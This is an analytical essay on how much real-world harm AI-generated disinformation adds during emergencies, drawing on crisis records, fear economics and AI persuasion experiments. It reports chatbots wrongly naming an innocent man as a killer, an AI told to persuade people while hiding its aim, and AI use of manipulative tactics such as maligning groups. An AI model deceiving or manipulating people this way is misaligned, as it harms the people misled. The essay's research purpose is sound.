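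In other cases Stockwell gives the size of the audience but not what it did. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in late 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries. The image received more than 10 million views, but one person can view an image several times, and some viewers will have been sharing it to mock it. Even viewers who were fooled had no obvious harmful way to act on it that evening.

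The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran is the most relevant case for estimating a damage multiplier. Both sides circulated AI-generated videos of missile strikes on particular cities. Someone who believed one might have fled a safe district or avoided a safe road, and Stockwell writes that the videos "may have" added to the uncertainty of civilians looking for shelter. He does not report how many people changed their route or shelter, so this case cannot be used to estimate A.

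Several cases involve mistakes by chatbots and image tools, without any campaign. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, misidentified old footage from a Sudanese airport as an Indian strike on a Pakistani airbase. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, Grok named an innocent man as the killer. VOX-Pol's *Trigger Events, Digital Amplification, and Anti-Immigration Mobilisation in the UK* describes two people who reportedly went into hiding after threats, at least one of whom Grok had wrongly named. These are reports of real behaviour with victims, but a handful of people sending threats can cause this harm, so we can infer little from them about what share of a population would leave home or withdraw money.

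The cases support claims about what senders intend much better than claims about the effects of their posts. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports the researchers' warning that people increasingly use AI tools after attacks to spread conspiracy theories and incite violence. This is mainly a claim about what the senders are trying to do, and the examples support it. Stockwell goes further and writes that the threats contributed to "encouraging real-world harm". That could be true whether s is 1.1 or 10. His published account gives numbers for views and for the sources of posts, but not for people who acted because of them.

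Stockwell told Polish journalists that there was no evidence that AI had directly influenced election results, and that his team had not yet seen AI content on the scale needed to shift public attitudes significantly. Only about 4 to 5 percent of disinformation in the European elections came from AI tools. His conclusions about elections may not apply to the first hour of an emergency, but no effect has been measured there either.

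Part of the reason is that there is no agreed way to measure one. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that there is no established framework for measuring the impact of foreign states' information campaigns. Also, the CETaS collection includes only crises where AI threats appeared, so it can't show whether those crises went worse than similar ones without such threats. That comparison would require counting what people did in both groups.

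## The view that estimates should start from past crises

People who hold the third view start with past emergencies rather than persuasion experiments. They look at how many people fled or stopped flying, and what that cost. Neither the British bank survey nor the collected AI incidents include such counts. The people counted were frightened and had heard real news, and many had seen their neighbours leaving. The counts already include the effects of reach, the surviving share and the social multiplier, so nobody has to guess at them. Where no past event is similar enough, supporters turn to economic models of how frightened people work, spend and invest.

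### Why small accidents can have large effects

The theory behind this view is the social amplification of risk. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and expense. Their main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation it released, yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and led to stricter regulation and less use of reactors worldwide.

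The idea of amplification comes from communications theory. News of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, reporters, government agencies and friends, and each can strengthen or weaken parts of the message. Alarm tends to grow when coverage is heavy, experts disagree or the story is dramatic. People also consider what an event means for the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little lasting concern because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident can lead them to expect worse ones.

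The reaction then causes its own harm, which can spread to people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25 percent. The opposite of amplification can also happen, and Kasperson and colleagues point to indoor radon and smoking as serious dangers that people worry about too little.

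A disinformation campaign fits into this scheme as one more source of messages. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that large effects from minor events become "entirely possible" if sources of false information get into the mass media and nothing effective counters them. But they gave no numbers for these effects, and their framework doesn't specify how much a newspaper or a neighbour amplifies a message. It also has no rule for when people will play a danger up or down.

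Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a later theory could predict how the public would respond to a new risk. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still described it as a conceptual framework 24 years later. Experiments such as the one Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe have since measured how a message changes as it passes along a chain of people, but they don't show how many people in a frightened city would leave. The framework is a good reason to look for indirect harm, but estimating the size of that harm requires other evidence.

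### Putting a price on fear in Los Angeles

The main attempt to calculate a damage multiplier is by Giesecke, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of the regional economic impacts of catastrophic events*. They studied a hypothetical dirty bomb (an ordinary explosive mixed with radioactive material) in the financial district of Los Angeles. They based it on a US government planning scenario in which 180 people die and there is little property damage, and assumed that the district would close for 30 days of cleaning.

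The researchers had no real attack of this kind to measure, so they used a survey. According to CREATE, a centre for the economics of terrorism at the University of Southern California, they showed 625 people across the United States a mock newspaper article and newscasts about the attack. Asked about the situation six months after it, 41 percent said they would still not consider shopping or dining in the district. On average, employees wanted 25 percent more pay to return to work there. In *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, Burns compares the bomb with an earthquake that killed 195 people and also closed the affected area for 30 days. The earthquake caused much less concern, so the number of deaths can't explain the fear.

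The team turned the answers into the extra pay workers would require, the discount customers would require, and the extra return investors would require. They put these into a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates a whole economy in which prices, wages and investment adjust until supply meets demand. The direct losses from closed businesses, deaths and injuries came to just over $1 billion. Adding the effects of fear raised the total to nearly $16 billion over a decade. Burns estimates that about $15 was lost through fear for every dollar lost directly.

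The ratio was about 8 in an earlier version of the study, a working paper with the same title (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2010). That version had no survey, and its inputs came from published research on other hazards.

| Effect of fear | Evidence | Input chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want more pay | Premiums of 0.5 to 1.4% for jobs with a risk of injury | 0.25% |
| Investors want higher returns | Property prices 0 to 36% lower after disease outbreaks or near hazardous waste | 15% lower prices, converted to 20.2% higher returns |
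| Customers outside the county want a discount | Discounts of 4 to 54% in studies of risky food and of the Chernobyl nuclear accident | 25%, for food, tourism and similar goods |

The second row matters most. Under a standard formula, a 15 percent fall in property prices implies that investors expect about 2.4 percentage points less from a property that normally returns 12 percent a year. The researchers therefore assumed that investors would demand a return about a fifth higher to invest in the district.

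In the year of the attack, fear cost $35 million, against about $1.9 billion for everything else, because offices and residents can't move right away. Several years later, once investment and population had adjusted, fear cost $3.0 billion a year, and $2.9 billion of that came from the investors. Nearly the whole result therefore depends on choosing 15 percent from a range that began at zero.

The estimate also depends on how long the fear lasts. Giesecke and colleagues assumed, "for argument", that the annual loss would rise in a straight line to a peak in year five and disappear by year ten. That gives $15.35 billion, or 8.09 times the direct loss. With the same peak, their formula would give a ratio of about 4 if the loss lasted half as long and about 16 if it lasted twice as long. A shorter scare would probably also have a lower peak, because investors would have less time to withdraw.

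The survey doesn't explain why the ratio rose from 8 to 15. It rose because the direct loss fell from $1.9 billion to just over $1 billion, while the cost of fear was about $15 billion in both versions. It is odd that the cost of fear barely changed, since the extra pay that workers wanted was a hundred times higher in the survey than in the working paper. In the 2010 model, a rise of that size would add roughly $4 billion a year to the loss. If the later model treated pay in the same way, other inputs must have fallen.

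Several things could make the true ratio lower. The 41 percent is a level of stated intentions, like the answers in the British bank survey, and many people in a nationwide panel would never have dined in downtown Los Angeles anyway. Giesecke and colleagues left out business relocation, although about 95 percent of the firms around the World Trade Center survived the 2001 attacks by relocating. *Business interruption impacts of a terrorist attack on the electric power system* (2007), a study of a different Los Angeles disaster, estimated that customers could reduce the shock of a blackout to their businesses by as much as 86 percent. Shoppers who avoid Los Angeles may also spend their money in another city, which would make the national loss smaller than the county's.

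Evidence from real attacks nevertheless suggests that lasting losses of this size are plausible. *The Effect of Terrorism on Employment and Consumer Sentiment* compares American counties where terrorist attacks succeeded with counties where they failed, and estimates that successful attacks reduced jobs and earnings by about 2 percent in the following years. The largest annual loss for Los Angeles County in the 2010 model is only about 0.6 percent of output, though a single attack affects a smaller part of such a large county.

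In estimates for the September 2001 attacks, fear also accounts for most of the loss. Giesecke and colleagues cite one estimate of about $240 billion in lost output from the drop in air travel. Another was less than half as large, about $100 billion, because it allowed for the decline that had already begun before the attacks. This was still more than 80 percent of the total loss, so fear caused at least four dollars of loss for every dollar from other causes.

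All of these ratios compare sums of money, mostly over several years. *The Role of Behavioral Responses in the Total Economic Consequences* (Rose, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2017) applies the same approach to simulated attacks on an airport and an airliner, again to estimate economic losses. Multiplying the expected deaths from an attack by 15 would be a mistake, because the Los Angeles model doesn't include deaths caused by fear.

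### Leaving Three Mile Island

The most striking ratio for an evacuation comes from Three Mile Island. The governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, and everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, estimates that about 3,400 people would have left if only those advised to leave had gone. It says that as many as 200,000 did, or about 39 percent of the population within 15 miles. On those figures, up to about 59 people left for each person advised to.

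Both numbers are open to dispute. The 200,000 is an upper figure from a group that opposes nuclear power. It equals 39 percent of the people within 15 miles only if more than half a million lived there; otherwise it includes people from further away or is too high. The 3,400 understates how many people the advice should have caused to leave, because small children don't evacuate alone. If each person advised to leave had taken two relatives, about 10,000 people would have gone, and the ratio would be about 20. With half as many evacuees, it would be about 10, which is still many times the reaction officials had asked for.

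This happened without a hostile campaign. Senior staff at the nuclear regulator had advised the state to evacuate people, based on partly wrong information, and nearby schools closed. Kasperson and colleagues say public fear was certainly increased by a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days. So the 59 already includes the effects of alarming and mistaken information, and it describes the baseline reaction, B, that a campaign would have added to.

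The ratio also compares numbers of people, not amounts of harm. Evacuees travelled a median of 85 miles, according to NIRS, and some of those trips may have ended in crashes, but the figures for evacuees don't show how many. Estimates at the time were that radiation would cause about one extra cancer death among the more than two million people living within 50 miles. Even a few road deaths would therefore make the ratio of indirect to direct deaths large, without making the evacuation a great disaster.

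### Driving after September 2001

Gigerenzer (2006) did measure deaths in a second case. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, he argued that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 some Americans drove long distances because they were afraid to fly, and that some of them died as a result because driving is more dangerous. Airline travel was 20 percent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12 percent lower in December. Growth in miles driven rose from 0.9 percent a year before the attacks to about 3 percent over the next twelve months. The increase was at first largest on rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place, and it stopped after about a year.

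To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine to each average, because the first eight months of 2001 had averaged nine more crashes a month than those years. Crashes exceeded this baseline by 317 in the last three months of 2001 and by 1,188 in the first nine months of 2002, or 1,505 in total. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 deaths.

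He compared this with the 256 people who died on the four hijacked planes and found six times as many deaths on the roads. But the attacks killed about 3,000 people in total, and the extra road deaths were about half that number. The 3,000 is the right comparison for a damage multiplier because it counts the people the attacks killed directly.

Gigerenzer's numerator is uncertain too. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he had made the same argument from only three months of data and estimated 353 extra deaths. In *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, Sivak and Flannagan used the trend from 2000 to 2001 as their baseline and estimated 1,018 for the same three months, nearly three times as many.

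Critics replied with a paper of the same main title, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*. In its subtitle they ask whether the claim is an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what individuals did from group totals. National totals can't show that the people who died had given up a flight. New security checks also made flying slower, so some people may have driven for convenience rather than from fear.

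Miles driven grew about 2 percentage points faster than before, but the extra crashes Gigerenzer estimated are roughly 4 percent of a normal year's. Extra driving would therefore explain only about half of them, unless the added miles were unusually dangerous. Stress may also have made people drive worse, which would be a different indirect effect of the attacks. Gigerenzer stresses that his number is an estimate, because a study without an experiment can't rule out every other cause.

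The effect did not appear in Spain. After bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but they didn't drive more, and fatal highway accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests this is because Spain has less of a car culture, better public transport and more experience of terrorism. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that after the London bombings of 2005 people used the underground less and bicycle accidents increased. The extra harm seems to depend on what people switch to when they avoid the thing they fear, so a ratio from one country can be badly wrong in another.

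### A ceiling on what a campaign could add

None of these ratios is a damage multiplier, because each measures the public's whole reaction, not just what a campaign added. Researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of propaganda when a broadcast happened to reach some places and not others, but the crises above offer no such comparison. Three Mile Island shows how large B can be, but not how many more people a false message would have prompted to act.

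We can't defend the ratios by assuming that fear grows in proportion to deaths. Giesecke and colleagues describe experiments by two of their team, William Burns and Paul Slovic, in which people read about invented disasters that killed no one, a few people or many. The number of deaths had little effect on how risky people thought the world had become, but terrorism had a large effect. If the reaction stays about the same while the direct harm doubles, the ratio roughly halves.

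Past crises can still limit the answer. At Three Mile Island, as in Graniteville, a campaign could have moved only the people who stayed, about 61 percent by NIRS's figures. A similar limit is possible for deaths. Suppose an attack kills 3,000 people, and a campaign makes the public react as Americans did, with 1,595 extra road deaths, instead of as Spaniards did, with none. M would be about 1.5. If the attack killed 200 people, the same change in behaviour would make M about 9.

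These limits are loose, and the second depends on the assumption that no campaign could cause a worse reaction than the American one. That assumption is untested, because the record contains no case of a capable attacker trying to cause one. Ratios from overreactions also give no limit for a campaign that persuades people to ignore a real danger.

Defenders of the third view can reply that a planner may need only the limit. Someone deciding how many buses and shelters a city needs has to know how many people might leave, and it matters little whether they leave because of a rumour, a confused official or a hostile campaign. The Los Angeles model shows how such a number can help with a decision without identifying who frightened investors. Giesecke and colleagues calculated that keeping the district closed for another month of cleaning would cost $1.9 billion. If half of the losses from fear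 came from worry about leftover radiation, the extra month would be worthwhile only if it cut those losses by at least 31 percent.

The reply is convincing for anyone able to prepare for the worst case. It is less helpful to a government choosing between wider roads and better defences against disinformation, because that choice depends on how much of the reaction a campaign would cause. It is also less helpful to someone deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release, because a ceiling taken from 1979 or 2001 is the same whether or not the model exists.

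## Whether attitudes changed by AI turn into actions, and how long the change lasts

The three views first disagree about what happens after a message changes someone's mind. People who expect M to stay close to 1 think that few of the people persuaded will act, and that the change fades within weeks. People who expect a large M think that someone who believes a gas cloud is coming will act at once, and needs to stay convinced for only an hour. People who start from past crises count actions directly, so the question arises only when they estimate how much a campaign would add to the count. In the formula, the disagreement is about c, the number of people who newly act for each person whose attitude changes, and about how much of the effect remains when people have to act.

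### How far AI moves opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. Most of the team works at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

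The persuasive AI moved opinions about 14 points further than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary Prolific workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and the best of them won £1,000. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

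When the researchers held the AI's reply length and speed close to those of the coached debaters, it lost its advantage and persuaded people only as well as the debaters did. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone explained less, and participants mostly could not tell which partners were making false claims.

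This agrees with two large 2025 studies of political persuasion, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise. The *Science* study found that the amount of factual material in an AI's replies mattered more than model size or personal tailoring. The *Nature* study, with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, also found that AI persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

For a fast emergency, the result at human length is the most useful one. A typical participant read more than 1,700 words from the unrestricted AI, and few people will read that much during an emergency. A false evacuation warning is a few lines long. At that length an AI probably has little advantage over a skilled human writer, so any effect AI adds would have to come mainly from sending more messages, sooner. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, since even the slowed-down AI held a conversation, and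 nobody in the study received just one short alert.

The 14 points are also a different quantity from the 13 points that Chen and colleagues measured, which meant 13 more supporters in every hundred people. The 14 points are an average shift on a scale of agreement, which could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way. To estimate A, we need to know how many people switch between staying and leaving, and we can't get that number from the average.

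### Petitions and donations

Part of the same team measured actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 14,779 British adults through Prolific in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to get them to sign a petition without revealing this aim. The petitions were real, from established organisations, and covered subjects such as nuclear war, animal welfare and child poverty. The researchers counted only participants who finished signing on a separate website, which required their name and email address.

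| Action | Cost to the participant | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the petition (2025) | Name and email address | 12.8 more people per hundred |
| Sign the petition (2026) | Name and email address | 19.7 more people per hundred |
| Leave money with the petition's sponsor instead of switching it to another charity | None | 11.3 more people per hundred |
| Direct 25p of the researchers' money to the sponsor | None | 6.1 more people per hundred |
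| Give up some of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | Their own money | 4.9 percent more of the bonus |
| Click up to 100 times to raise money | Effort | 2.3 more clicks |

These are large effects for a seven-minute chat. The signatures were real, whereas Chen and colleagues estimated votes. The effects are smaller where people gave up money or effort, although the units differ too much for a strict comparison. The clicking result is also no longer significant when the child poverty petition is excluded.

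The donation experiment in the comparison with human experts found a much larger effect for almost the same request. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk either to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percent more of the bonus than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percent more. The canvassers had to type, which is presumably not how they usually raise money.

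The 21.3 is a share of the money, and much of the AI's lead came from donors giving larger amounts. The AI persuaded only about 6 more people in every hundred to give anything than the canvassers did. The 6 is the better guide to how much AI adds to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to evacuate.

An AI raised giving by 4.9 percent of the bonus in one experiment and by 21.3 percent in the other. The charities, sums, models and instructions all differed, and either result alone would have been a poor guide to the other. Applying an effect size (d) measured with a petition to an evacuation is a much larger extrapolation than applying one of these results to the other.

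### Persuasion against mobilisation

In the petition experiments, the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it changed actions mostly among those who did. This matches the distinction political scientists draw between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already think. Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as prior supporters if they rated the petition above 5 out of 7 beforehand. The other group included people with no strong view, so the result does not show that opponents in particular changed their minds.

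A rough calculation suggests that most of the extra signatures came from mobilising people who already supported the petitions. The 2026 experiment raised support by 0.15 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves at most about 6 in every 100 people from opposing to supporting. Yet almost 20 more in every 100 signed. Even if everyone who switched sides also signed, about 14 of those 20 must already have been supporters.

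Dividing the action effect by the attitude effect would therefore give a c of more than 3, and a c that high makes no sense as a conversion rate. The formula d = c × a leaves out people who act without changing their minds. A better version is

d = c × a + m

where m is the number of people per hundred who already agreed and whom the message prompts to act.

In a chemical release, the people who could contribute to m are those who already think they may be in danger but have not left. Because they suspect there is a gas cloud, a false message may only have to tell them when to leave and which road to take. This supports the argument that a weak message can move many people once an event has alarmed them.

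The comparison with petitions probably exaggerates m, though. People who support a petition but haven't signed it have often never seen it. An alarmed person who is still at home may have no car, may have a parent who can't travel, or may be waiting for police instructions, and a message does little about the first two problems.

### Is there really no link between attitudes and actions?

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on people's attitudes is a poor predictor of its effect on their actions. Their evidence includes two correlations between the effect on support and the effect on signing. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

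Fifteen and eight data points are very few for estimating a correlation, even though thousands of people took part. By the usual formula, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05 from 15 points, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.18 from eight points. So there could still be a moderately strong link.

The effects on action also varied little between strategies, which makes a link with the effects on attitudes hard to see. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, while their effects on support varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Judging from the statistical test that Hackenburg and colleagues report, about 30 percent of the variation in signing between strategies is due to chance, which leaves a narrow range in which to look for a pattern.

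The direct comparisons between strategies are better evidence, because each involves about a thousand people or more per group and doesn't depend on a handful of data points. When the researchers told the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue, support for the petition rose by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 under other instructions. But signing rose by 12 percentage points with the factual instructions and 13 with the others. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. The best at getting signatures was a mixture in which the AI could use any of the other methods, including helping people make a concrete plan and getting them to agree to small steps first.

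The message that changes the most minds is not reliably the one that gets the most people to act. This doesn't show that attitudes and actions are unrelated. The correlations compare one version of the AI with another, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were more likely to sign. People who believe a petition is wrong presumably still don't sign it.

Another possibility, given the similarity of the eight strategies, is that much of the effect came from spending time on the petition's cause or hearing a direct request, whatever the AI wrote. Everyone in the experiment could sign at the end, but the control group had talked about subjects such as recycling or antibiotics, while the others had spent seven minutes on the petition's cause with an AI trying to get their signature. No group received only a one-line request to sign, so we can't tell how much the conversation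 added to a simple request. This matters a good deal in a crisis, because anyone can send a one-line request to a whole city without AI.

Pooled estimates of AI persuasion can't resolve this, because they mix different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies that measured attitudes, intentions, compliance or how persuasive people thought a message was. For each study, it used whichever measure came closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. That rule is sensible, but the resulting average doesn't estimate a or d.

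### Results that don't travel

The Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, covered more subjects and places, and its results for one subject were a poor guide to the others. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in Britain, the United States and India. On finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. The AI was better than the static cards at changing people's allocations and at getting them to stake the bonus. On public policy, more people agreed to sign a petition after talking to the AI, but they were no more likely to give money. On health, people changed their beliefs but were no more likely to act on them.

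Some of the difference may come from the cards. All of them argued for one side, so the control group also received persuasive material. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well, which left the AI less to add. Comparing AI with cards makes its effects look smaller than comparing it with a neutral chat would, but it comes closer to measuring how much AI adds, because an attacker without AI could still write leaflets. Compared with the cards, the AI produced extra actions for some requests and none for others.

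Responses also differed between countries on every subject and measure. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, even though fewer of them came to hold their existing belief more strongly. c seems to vary between countries, but the researchers pooled the AI and card groups for this analysis. Indian participants may be more willing to sign and give regardless of who asks, which would affect B as much as A.

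In the study's policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, which seems to contradict the idea that fear makes AI persuasion more dangerous. Change was greater when the AI made people doubt their surroundings or maligned other groups. Explicitly telling the AI to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing such tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but in most comparisons the instruction made no difference to what participants believed or did.

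We should not rely on the finding about fear, because it is a correlation and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the many relationships they tested at once. The AI may also have turned to fear because participants were already resisting. The participants were calm and reading about public policy, where a frightening argument can easily seem manipulative. Someone who can smell the gas is in a different position, and whether fear changes how easily people move is a separate question.

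### From cheap actions to costly ones

Leaving home in an emergency is much harder than signing a petition. It takes hours, may mean paying for a hotel or losing a day's wages, and sometimes means leaving animals behind. Both Hackenburg teams note that the actions they studied were easy and that the effects might not carry over to harder ones. In their review of research on intentions and behaviour, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) report that people are more likely to follow through on an intention when the action is easy. They also report that the gap comes mainly from people who mean to act and then don't, and much less from people who act without having meant to.

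The best general figure for the gap comes from *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), a meta-analysis by the same two psychologists. They pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in strengthening the intentions of a randomly chosen group, then checked what people did. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so a little over half of the change carried through. These experiments show how much behaviour changes when someone deliberately shifts intentions, which the fairly high correlation between the two in ordinary surveys (about 0.53) does not.

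Researchers can use hurricanes to check whether people take a demanding action they said they would take. Whitehead (2003), in *Environmental Risk and Averting Behavior*, used a telephone survey of households on the North Carolina coast from January 1999, a few months after Hurricane Bonnie. Interviewers asked each household whether it would evacuate for a hurricane of a given category, from 1 to 5. After two hurricanes arrived later that year, the interviewers called back to ask what people had done.

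About 25 percent of people had said they would leave for a category 1 or 2 storm, but 14 percent left when Dennis approached as a category 1 hurricane. For Floyd, the comparison depends on which strength people had in mind. Floyd came up the coast as a strong category 4 and weakened to a category 3 as it reached North Carolina. Fifty percent had said they would leave for a category 4 and 33 percent for a category 3, and 34 percent left. Across the two storms, the share who evacuated ranged from a little over half of the share who had said they would to about the same.

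People failing to act on their intentions may not explain all of the shortfall. The interviewers could not reach many of the original households again. Of the households they lost, 31 percent had evacuated during Bonnie, compared with 22 percent of those they reached, so the remaining sample was less inclined to leave. The evacuation orders for each storm may also have differed from the ones people had imagined.

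In Whitehead's statistical model, the same factors influenced real and hypothetical evacuation decisions, including an official order to leave, living in a mobile home and having a pet. Most of them had a similar weight in both, but people were more willing to leave when the question was hypothetical. After a correction for this bias, the model predicted actual evacuation with only small errors. I think this is the best evidence that survey answers about demanding emergency actions can predict behaviour, although hurricanes give days of warning and coastal residents have seen them before. Even among these households, only 46 percent had an evacuation plan at the time of the first survey.

 

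PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, describes a survey that questioned the same people before and after a hurricane. The strongest predictor of whether they evacuated was how much danger they thought they were in. Almost half of those who left did not live in areas under a mandatory order, and the researchers suspected that some had misunderstood or been misinformed about the orders. These results are preliminary and correlational, but they suggest that a false message about where the danger is would affect the belief most closely linked to evacuation. Few studies follow people through a disaster in this way, and *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, a systematic review, calls for more.

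How an assessor can handle c depends on what the study measured. If it measured an action close to the harmful one, c is unnecessary, because the study gives d directly. If it measured only intentions, multiplying by a number between a half and 1 is defensible, based on the hurricane surveys and the 47 experiments. The British bank study counted about two thirds of the people who said they would move their money, which is within this range. If the study measured only attitudes, no general figure is available. In the DeepMind health conversations c was close to zero, while in the petition experiments most of the effect on action did not come through attitudes.

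An assessor working from attitude data therefore has to judge c from the content of the belief. A belief that gas will reach your street in an hour could have a c not far below that of a hurricane warning, but nobody has tested this experimentally, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

### How long the change lasts

Effects on attitudes fade a good deal over months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their comparison of AI with human experts, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

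About four and a half months after the first experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

Fading seriously limits what one conversation can do in an election, but it hardly matters in an evacuation. The effects that Chen and colleagues measured roughly halved in five weeks. At that rate, an effect loses less than 0.2 percent of its strength in two hours. Even an effect that halved every day would lose only about 6 percent. Fading would noticeably reduce the damage from a two-hour emergency only if the effect halved within a few hours.

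None of these studies measured an effect a few hours after the conversation, so a fast early drop is possible. Two smaller experiments make it less likely. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants, including the control group. On average, people who talked with an AI became more willing than the control group to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was the same size 14 days later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but the experiment had only about 50 participants and the result barely reached significance. Neither subject resembles a rumour about a gas leak, which officials may deny within minutes. In an emergency, the effect is much more likely to disappear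 because of a denial than because people forget.

People can forget an intention faster than their attitude fades. Sheeran and Webb cite a laboratory study in which 8 percent of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 percent forgot when something else divided their attention. A message telling people to leave now gives them little to remember, but one telling them to avoid a certain hospital, or to ignore the all-clear when it comes, depends on their memory while they have a lot on their minds.

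An estimate for a fast emergency should start from the effect measured straight after the message. Chen and colleagues used the five-week figure of 5 points to estimate votes, which was reasonable for an election. For a chlorine leak, that figure would understate the attitude effect by a factor of about 2.6, since the immediate effect was 13 points. Using the immediate figure raises the estimate of M, but it corrects only for fading. The participants in all these studies had agreed to pay attention for money, so the discounts for reach and inattention still apply.

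Durability matters when the campaign comes long before the crisis. An attacker might spend months persuading residents that official alerts are false, so that they stay at home when a real one arrives. On the ten-month figures, about a seventh of a single conversation's effect would remain by then. The attacker could repeat the conversations, and people already talk to chatbots often, but Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repetition would sustain or increase the effect.

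## Whether fear, uncertainty and time pressure make people easier to move

Participants in the experiments by Chen, Akbulut, Hackenburg and their colleagues were in no danger when they talked to AI models. A campaign during a chemical release would reach people who are frightened, uncertain and short of time, and the three views disagree about whether such people are easier to move. Those who expect a large M think they are, because fear and haste make people readier to act on whatever they hear. Those who expect M to stay close to 1 think people in danger look for confirmation first and have little patience for a stranger's message. Those who start from past crises say their counts already include frightened and hurried people, so the question matters only if a campaign could do something that no past rumour did.

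Fear, uncertainty and time pressure can each change both reach, r, and the effect on the people reached, d, in the formula, and can move them in opposite directions. For example, someone in a hurry may read much less but believe more of it.

### Fear

Most research on fear and persuasion is about fear appeals, messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of a comparison group. On average, the frightening message moved people by 0.29 standard deviations.

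The table shows what an effect of that size could mean for A, assuming that people's readiness to leave home follows a bell curve and that the whole 0.29 applies to the decision to leave.

| Would leave without the message | Would leave after it | Extra people per hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 6 |
| 25% | 35% | 10 |
| 50% | 61% | 11 |
| 59% (as in Graniteville, one to two miles out) | 70% | 11 |
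| 90% | 94% | 4 |

The gain is largest when about half the public would leave anyway, which fits the argument that a message has the most effect when many people are already close to acting.

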